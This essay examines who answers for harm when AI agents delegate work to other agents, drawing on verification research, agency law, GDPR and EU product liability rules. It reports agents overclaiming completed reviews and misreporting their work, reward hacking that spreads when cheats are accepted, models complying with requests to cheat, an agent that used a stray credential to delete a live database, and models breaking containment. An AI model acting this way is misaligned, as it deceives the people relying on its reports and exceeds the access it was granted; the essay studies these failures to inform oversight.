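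An agent's output can also be signed. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes evidence of exactly which bytes an agent released and who authorised each handover. This would stop the customs broker from denying that its agent had written "400", but it wouldn't stop the agent from writing it. According to the paper, a signature also can't establish that an output was harmless. Proof of permission and proof of origin are worth having, but they mainly help investigators after something has gone wrong.

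### Do agents report their own work truthfully?

If the coordinating agent can't watch the customs agent, it has to rely on a report such as "all documents checked, declaration filed". There is now fairly direct evidence on how reliable such reports are.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on 12 models to review collections of files, then compared the agents' final reports with logs of which files they had opened. All the files were short enough for the models to read in full. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap.

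The measure was generous, because a file counted as read if a single distinctive line had reached the agent. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The tests covered only file reviews, so the percentages may not carry over to customs work, but checking shipping documents is a similar job.

When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate to sub-agents, the reviews covered more files, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading. The researchers also quote Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A false statement can then reach the user under the name of an agent that only repeated it, much as a distributor's claim can enter government records under the exporter's name.

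Passing a test doesn't prove that an agent's report is true either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified false claims in agents' reports and found that 69.3 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. This is a share of the false claims, so it doesn't show how often agents make them. In one case, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes in some cases that the tests didn't cover.

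Users also encounter agents that misreport their own actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found this in 10.3 per cent of the failures that users described. People rarely post about an agent that worked well, and they can't post about a false report they never noticed, so this figure isn't the rate in ordinary use.

### When agents check one another

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of agents working together in seven software frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that they sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification of the task. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models alone won't be enough, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organisation.

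Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the old failure rates are probably out of date, but the point about organisation holds up better. The US export officials left suspicious companies off a watch list because nobody was making sure that each finding reached the next person, not because they were incompetent or corrupt. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a comparable failure among agents working in sequence to forecast an event. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence.

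*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports better-controlled experiments, which tested more than 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get round the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. The rate rose to 94 per cent when agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

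Vaid also had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always with the label "rejected", cheated themselves. That rate, 34 per cent, is far higher than among agents working alone but far lower than after an acceptance. Vaid writes in the abstract that rejection offers "little protection", but the paper's later description, "partial protection", seems to fit the numbers better.

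This suggests that the weak point is the shared record rather than the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the work, but it stayed in the record, where other agents saw a method that passed the test. In the shipping example, a customs agent might see that another agent got a declaration through by entering a false product code. A "rejected" label would discourage the agent from copying the trick, but the agent would also learn from it how the trick works. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

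Warnings worked well if they came early. When the record didn't label the cheat as accepted or rejected, a chat warning from an honest agent reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. If the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning. Correcting the record later helped somewhat. When it also showed that auditors had overturned the acceptance, 68 per cent of agents copied the cheat, compared with 96 per cent when it didn't.

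There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to a delegation chain. Vaid's agents mostly worked side by side and could read one another's code, whereas the customs agent may receive only a short instruction. When fresh agents took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated on a new problem, slightly more than the 32 per cent that cheated without the earlier exposure. The results also depended on the model. Most of the tests used one OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A firm might therefore gain more from choosing its checking agent carefully than from adding several more that run on the same model, since they may all miss the same mistakes.

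### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent verify the next one's work and pass a signed report back up the chain. The coordinating agent would check the booking and confirm that the booking agent had checked the customs declaration. As in correspondent banking, this keeps the amount of checking manageable, but the coordinating agent would still be relying on the booking agent's signed attestation that the customs work scored "0.87 for quality". The booking agent chose the customs agent and gets paid when the job is done, so the booking agent's owner has little reason to look for faults.

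They also suggest that agents put down a deposit, which they lose if their work is bad. A large enough deposit would address the problem of the shell company with nothing to lose. In one of their sample messages, an agent bids 5 dollars for a job and offers a deposit of 50 cents. The figures are only illustrative, but a deposit that small wouldn't deter an agent's owner from cutting corners on a declaration that could hold up 40 pumps at the port.

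Their most practical idea is to agree on the evidence before work begins and have an agent decline the job if it can't supply it. The coordinating agent could require the customs office's registration number for the declaration and the carrier's record that the container is on board. It should then look both up itself instead of accepting a copy from the booking agent. A false report would then have to match records that the agents don't control, just as a false oil attestation has to be consistent with market prices.

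For software, the equivalent is a set of tests the agents haven't seen, and Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes them. Agents can't easily tailor their work to such tests, but the tests may still miss a fault. Cryptographic proofs can also show that an agent ran a particular program correctly on particular data, without revealing the data. They can't show that the data was true, so a correct calculation of export duty on 400 pumps would pass even if the data about the pumps was false.

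Many tasks leave no outside record. If the pump maker asks for the most reliable carrier and the booking agent recommends one after reading three reviews instead of thirty, the shortcut won't appear in any public register. A second agent could repeat a random, unannounced sample of such searches, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. The pump maker would have to pay for the extra work, and on a 6,000-euro shipment it may decide that an occasional poor choice of carrier costs less.

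## Who answers when an agent's subcontractor causes harm?

Tokens and logs can show which agent gave work to which, but someone still has to pay when the work does damage. Existing law on human agents and subcontractors provides several ways to decide who pays, though they work less well when the firm at fault has no money.

### A leak three firms away

A physiotherapy clinic in Lyon uses an AI agent, run by a software company, to handle its appointments and invoices. To prepare some insurance invoices, this agent hires a billing firm's agent. That agent finds a scanning firm on an online marketplace and hires its agent to turn 3,000 patients' referral letters into text. The scanning firm's agent saves the letters in a folder that anyone on the internet can open, and a stranger copies them. Suppose the leak costs each patient 500 euros, or 1.5 million in total.

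| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could pay (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | That the letters were medical | Which files it handed over | 200,000 |
| Software company | The billing firm's name | Its own agent and the choice of billing firm | 10 million |
| Billing firm | The scanning firm's name | The choice of scanning firm | 400,000 |
| Scanning firm | Its instructions | The folder | 20,000 |
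| Marketplace | Both firms' accounts | Who may advertise | Tens of millions |
| Model developers | Nothing about this job | How the models generally behave | Billions |

The scanning firm could have prevented the leak most easily, but if it alone has to pay, each patient gets less than 7 euros. It may also have known the least about what was at stake. In the *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) experiments, a subordinate agent sees only the instruction the first agent passes on, not the original task. The scanning firm's agent could likewise have received "convert these files" without being told they were medical.

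Perhaps no employee at any of the three firms was watching either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the person responsible for an agent as liable for its acts but absent when it acts, and here that applies to all three firms.

### Subagents in agency law

*Agentic AI Part II*, a note by the law firm FKKS, points out that an AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court. JOLT Digest quotes the traditional legal view that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In law, then, only the companies can be agents or subagents, whatever their software does.

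If the clinic were in the United States, a court might start with the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of judge-made law. Section 3.15 defines a subagent as someone an agent appoints to do what the agent agreed to do for the principal, and "for whose conduct the appointing agent is responsible to the principal". So the billing firm would answer for the scanning firm, and the software company would answer to the clinic for the billing firm.

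This depends on two conditions. Agency requires the agent to act on the principal's behalf and under its control, and a company that only sells software may not qualify. The agent also needs actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent. If the clinic's contract allows the software company to "use partners", the company probably has that authority. It is less clear that those words allow the partners to hire partners of their own.

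The bigger problem is that section 3.15 protects the clinic, not the patients who were harmed. Under California Civil Code § 2351, an agent that lawfully appoints a sub-agent isn't responsible to third persons for the sub-agent's acts. The patients could still sue the software company for choosing the billing firm carelessly, but they would have to prove the carelessness. Employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, but the Restatement limits this to workers whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how they do the job. An outside scanning firm normally decides that for itself.

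Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying these rules directly to software. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to computer science for ways to prevent them. One way is through application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to make requests of each other. For example, the clinic's records system could block a billing agent from retrieving whole letters. That might have prevented this leak, but it doesn't help decide who pays for a leak that has already happened.

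### The sub-processor rule

The clinic is in France, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The clinic is the "controller" because it decides why and how its patients' data are used. The other three firms are "processors", which handle the data on its behalf. Under Article 28(4), each processor must impose the same data protection duties on the next one (a flow-down duty). If a later processor fails to meet these duties, the first one remains fully liable to the controller, even if it didn't know.

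It was unclear how far down the chain the clinic itself must look until Denmark's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators. The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) concludes that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor in the chain readily available, however low the risk. One reason is that if a firm in the middle becomes insolvent or unreachable, the controller must contact the next one directly.

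The duty to examine those firms is more flexible. The clinic may rely on what the software company tells it, but must ask further questions if the information seems incomplete or wrong. Medical letters need closer checks than a list of newsletter subscribers. The clinic doesn't have to collect every subcontract, but it should check a sample. The EDPB warns that contract clauses alone can't prove that anyone carries out the promised safeguards. The clinic must still know who all the processors are, whereas a correspondent bank doesn't need a list of the banks behind its respondent.

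AI agents can add processors to the chain faster than the authorisation rules allow. Each new processor needs the clinic's prior written authorisation. The clinic can approve firms one at a time, and an unanswered request then counts as a refusal. It can also give general permission, but it must then hear about each new firm early enough to object. An agent that finds a scanning firm on a marketplace and sends it the letters two seconds later follows neither procedure. The software company could comply by restricting the chain to firms on a list the clinic has already seen, but its agents would lose some of the flexibility that makes them useful.

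Patients have their own right to compensation under Article 82. They can claim the whole loss from any controller or processor that shares responsibility for it, and whoever pays can claim the others' shares back. The clinic has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. A processor is liable to patients only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored the controller's instructions. If the software company did neither, its liability under Article 28(4) is to the clinic, which has only 200,000 euros of its own. If the clinic went bankrupt, its claim against the software company would belong to all its creditors, including the patients.

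### When the customer is a bank

If the clinic were a bank or an insurer, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) would also apply. It covers the technology services that financial companies buy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* sets detailed subcontracting rules for services that support critical or important functions.

Before signing, the bank must decide whether its supplier may subcontract and establish that the supplier can identify all the relevant subcontractors. The contract must make the supplier responsible for their services and require it to monitor them. Subcontractors must give the bank and its regulators the same rights of access and inspection as the supplier does. The bank may use the supplier's risk assessment, but this doesn't reduce the bank's final responsibility.

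The supplier must tell the bank about important changes to its subcontracting in advance and wait until the bank approves them or the notice period ends without an objection. The bank can therefore consent by staying silent, whereas the GDPR's case-by-case procedure requires actual approval. If the supplier goes ahead despite an objection, the bank can end the contract.

The draft went further, according to Linklaters' *Commission rejects DORA subcontracting rules*. One article would have required contracts that let financial companies monitor the technology supply chain and see the agreements between suppliers and subcontractors. The Commission rejected it in January 2025 because it exceeded the drafters' legal mandate, and the European Supervisory Authorities (2025), which had written the draft, accepted the deletion. The final version still requires banks to consider the risks posed by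 the chain's length and complexity. Even in this heavily regulated industry, companies must therefore know the chain but have much less of a duty to inspect it.

### If liability depended on knowledge

Under a rule like the knowledge standard in export control, the software company would pay only if it knew about the leak in advance or was aware of a high probability of one. It had never heard of the scanning firm, so it would probably pay nothing.

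This affects the choice of subcontractors. Suppose the software company can insist on a careful chain, which costs 2 euros more per job and cuts the chance of a leak from one in 100,000 jobs to one in a million. If a leak causes a loss of 1.5 million euros, the expected loss falls from 15 euros per job to 1.50. A company that must pay for every leak therefore saves 13.50 euros by spending 2. But if it pays only when the patients can prove knowledge, and they can do so in one case out of ten, it saves only 1.35 euros, which is less than the extra cost, so it chooses the cheaper chain.

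It is also unclear what counts as knowledge when a company uses AI agents. The billing firm's agent might log that the scanning firm has no security certificate, but no employee might read the log. Jones Walker, a law firm, discusses an argument by the legal scholars Gervais and Nay that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find intent. Courts infer intent from conduct and attribute employees' knowledge to their companies. They could likewise attribute the contents of the unread log to the billing firm, but a company might then prefer agents that record less.

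| Rule | Who answers for the scanning firm | To whom | Is knowledge necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement, section 3.15 | The firm that appointed it, and so on up the chain | The principal | No |
| GDPR, Article 28(4) | The first processor | The controller | No |
| DORA subcontracting rules | The supplier, by contract; the bank keeps final responsibility | The bank; regulators | No |
| Export-style knowledge standard | Only a firm that knew, or had strong reason to know | The government | Yes |

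### Laws aimed at software and AI

Article 25 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the "value chain", the companies that contribute to an AI product. A company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties. A provider must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs. But most of these duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, and an agent that sends invoices wouldn't normally be one. The Act also gives the patients no right to compensation. A separate directive on AI liability would have made claims for damages easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

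The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software, as Inside Privacy explains. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) adds that makers of defective components, including software developers, can also be liable. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes new duties to disclose evidence in court and new liability for online platforms. A company can't use a contract to limit what it owes to injured people, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

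Under the new directive, the patients could sue a rich model developer or the marketplace without proving carelessness, but they would need to show that a product was defective, and the scanning firm may simply have configured a sound one badly. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of personal data but leaves leaks to the GDPR. A patient who developed a recognised psychological illness because of the leak might have a claim, while one who spent 500 euros on new documents and legal advice probably wouldn't. The old directive still applies to products on the market before 9 December, as Pinsent Masons notes, so many of today's agents may stay outside the new rules for some time.

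California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as Assembly Bill 316, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. They can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. In a chain, the software company therefore can't blame its agent, but it can blame the billing firm, which can blame the scanning firm.

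### Rulings and accidents so far

Courts have been fairly strict with companies that offer AI systems to the public. Desai and Riedl note that Air Canada was held responsible for a price its customer-service chatbot had promised against the airline's wishes. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. In each case one company ran the system and dealt directly with the people affected.

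An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, involved more parties. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem in a test environment in late April. The agent found a credential for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

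Each company could plausibly blame another. PocketOS left a powerful credential where the agent could find it, the cloud provider's system accepted the deletion, and the agent's maker and the model's developer shaped the agent's behavior. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. That position rules out blaming the agent, but it doesn't settle how the four companies should share responsibility.

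*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) covers incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of containment and hacked other companies, and concludes that the law doesn't clearly establish who is liable. Those cases were comparatively easy because everyone could tell whose model had done the hacking. No court seems to have divided a loss among several firms whose agents had hired one another.

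Even careful firms will have accidents. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't remove the risk of harm to outsiders. If all three firms took reasonable care and the letters leaked anyway, the patients would bear the loss under a negligence rule.

### Delegation, cheating and blame

Experiments suggest that people behave worse when someone else carries out the act. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments based on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with a recipient. Some participants decided for themselves, while others hired agents to decide for them over repeated rounds. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants who hired agents tended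 to choose those who gave least, according to the summary in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. They could switch agents without having to ask anyone to be selfish.

Delegating also shifts the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put people in groups of four. One player could choose between an equal split of 5 points each and an unfair split that gave 9 points each to himself and a second player and 1 point each to the other two. He could also let the second player choose. A player who had received the small share could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the first player chose the unfair split himself, he received most of the punishment, but when he delegated and the second player chose it, the second player received most of it.

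In the clinic's case, the public would therefore probably direct its anger at the scanning firm, which has 20,000 euros. If the law followed people's sense of blame, the patients would have to seek compensation from that firm.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested delegation to machines. In one study, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on up to 6 cents. They could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with:

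- about 75 per cent when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow;
- about 50 per cent when they chose example data to train it;
- about 15 per cent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The last figure looks worse than it is, because anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from full accuracy counted as cheating. But people still cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the lie, both in a second study of 801 people and when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported.

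In a further experiment, people wrote instructions in plain language for human agents and for AI models. In the die-roll task, they didn't ask the models to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human agents. But the models complied more often. Across this task and one about tax, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though they earned more by complying. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. An explicit ban at the end of the user's prompt was the most effective way to reduce the models' compliance. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, so their compliance rates may no longer hold, while the findings about people are more likely to hold.

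When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent by its record of past reports, people preferred dishonest agents, as in the dictator game. An instruction to get the invoices out as cheaply as possible resembles the profit dial. The clinic never has to ask for a careless scanning firm, so a rule that punished only bad instructions would miss this.

The evidence is mixed. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people dealing with an AI model scored about the same on an index of considerate behaviour whether their partner had chosen to delegate to it (0.53) or it had taken over at random (0.55). According to the paper that summarises the dictator game, delegation made people more cooperative in a game about a shared risk. These experiments suggest that delegation can weaken people's restraint, but all of them involved small stakes and no threat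 of a lawsuit, so they don't show how firms would respond to liability.

### One firm to sue

A simple reform would make the first deployer, the firm that runs the agent the user gave the job to, liable for harm caused anywhere in the chain. In the example, this is the software company. The patients could claim all 1.5 million euros from it without finding the scanning firm, and the company could then try to recover the money from the firms further down the chain.

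The rule would suit the way agents hire one another. A patient can't easily reconstruct a chain that existed for four seconds, but does know the clinic, and the clinic knows the software company. Unlike the patients, the software company can also choose its subcontractors and write the contracts. It would have good reason to choose well, since it would gain 13.50 euros from every 2 euros it spent on a careful chain. It would also pay the same however many firms stood between it and the leak, so it would gain nothing by adding links.

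Technical proposals would make the delegator similarly answerable. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), an agent that passes on a task is liable if its sub-agent breaks the rules. *RAILS* (2026) proposes that both agents sign a new obligation at each handover to help determine whose record should suffer if a subdelegated task fails. An agent's record would then reflect its choice of subcontractors as well as its own work. Such records would help the software company recover money from the billing firm, but damage to an agent's reputation wouldn't compensate the patients.

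The rule fails if the first deployer is poor. The table gives the deployer's expected cost per job at different levels of wealth, assuming it can't lose more than it owns and recovers nothing from the others.

| Assets of the first deployer (euros) | Cheap chain | Careful chain, including the extra 2 euros | It chooses | Each patient gets after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 15.00 | 3.50 | Careful | 500 |
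| 300,000 | 3.00 | 2.30 | Careful | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 2.10 | Cheap | 33 |

The poorest firm has the lowest costs, so it can offer the lowest price. This is the judgment-proof problem again, and a rule that always targets the first deployer would encourage firms to make a company with few assets the first deployer. Regulators could require firms to hold minimum assets, which would protect the patients but leave the market to a few large companies. A mistake at one of them would affect many more clinics.

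Some firms would also stop serving clinics. If the software company earns 3 euros per job before these costs, it would lose 50 cents per job with a careful chain. It would have to raise its price or drop medical customers, as banks do when they de-risk. Some of these exits would be harmless, because patients in the cheap chain were bearing an expected loss of 15 euros per job without knowing it, and a service that survives only on those terms is priced too low. Exits do harm when firms also drop careful clinics because they can't tell them apart from careless ones.

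Collecting too much data is harder to defend. To prove where a leak began, the software company may demand copies of everything the billing and scanning firms handle, which would put three thousand medical letters on another set of servers. The EDPB's approach of listing the firms, their contacts and their tasks is a better model because the list contains no patient data.

The clinic might become careless too. An invoice needs only a name, a date and a treatment code, but sending the whole referral letter is easier. If the software company always pays for the harm, the clinic has little reason to remove the other details. A court could reduce the clinic's own claim for this carelessness, though reducing the patients' claims would be unfair.

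### Caps, insurance, registers and depth limits

A cap on liability would make the cost easier to predict and keep more firms in the market. It would affect the software company's choices in the same way as having fewer assets. With the numbers above, choosing the careful chain saves the company money only if it can lose more than about 222,000 euros. A cap of 500,000 euros would preserve its reason to choose the careful chain, but each patient would get 167 euros instead of 500. A cap of 200,000 euros would remove that reason and so defeat the purpose of the rule.

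Compulsory insurance for 1.5 million euros would pay the patients in full even if the first deployer had no assets. Its effect on care would depend on what the insurer could observe, as in Shavell's analysis. An insurer that knew which scanning firm was in the chain could charge at least 1.50 euros per job for the careful chain and 15 for the cheap one. If it charged everyone the same, the software company would save 2 euros by choosing the cheap chain. Insurers also worry about losses that occur together. If the same scanning firm kept letters from 1,000 such clinics in that folder, the loss would be 1.5 billion euros, and an insurer would probably exclude it or limit cover for it.

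A register of approved agents would spare each deployer from investigating every subcontractor. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* proposes to rate agents and give a chain the rating of its lowest-rated member, so a highly rated agent couldn't pass its privileges to an unqualified one. If medical letters required a high rating and the scanning firm's agent had a low one, the job would never have started. But the leak came from one badly configured folder, which a test of the agent months earlier might not have revealed. Every deployer that trusts the list would also miss any fault the registrar missed, as with the banks' shared questionnaires.

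Limits on depth are the easiest to describe and perhaps the easiest to avoid. If only one level of subcontractor is allowed below the software company, the company can hire the scanning firm directly. The scanning firm would then do the same work in the same folder, although the software company would at least know its name. The billing firm might also call the scanning service a "tool" instead of an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that agents can create sub-agents, often only for a single task, so one firm may use 20 agents without sending a file outside the company.

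A sensible limit would therefore count the firms that receive the data rather than the agents. It could also be a threshold instead of a ban, like the "liability firebreak" that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Before the letters went to a third firm, the billing firm's agent would have to either accept responsibility for whatever happened next or stop and ask a person at the clinic. Accepting responsibility would cover at most 400,000 euros here, so the software company might reasonably insist that the agent ask. Questions about 3,000 medical letters should be rare enough that an employee would read each one before approving.
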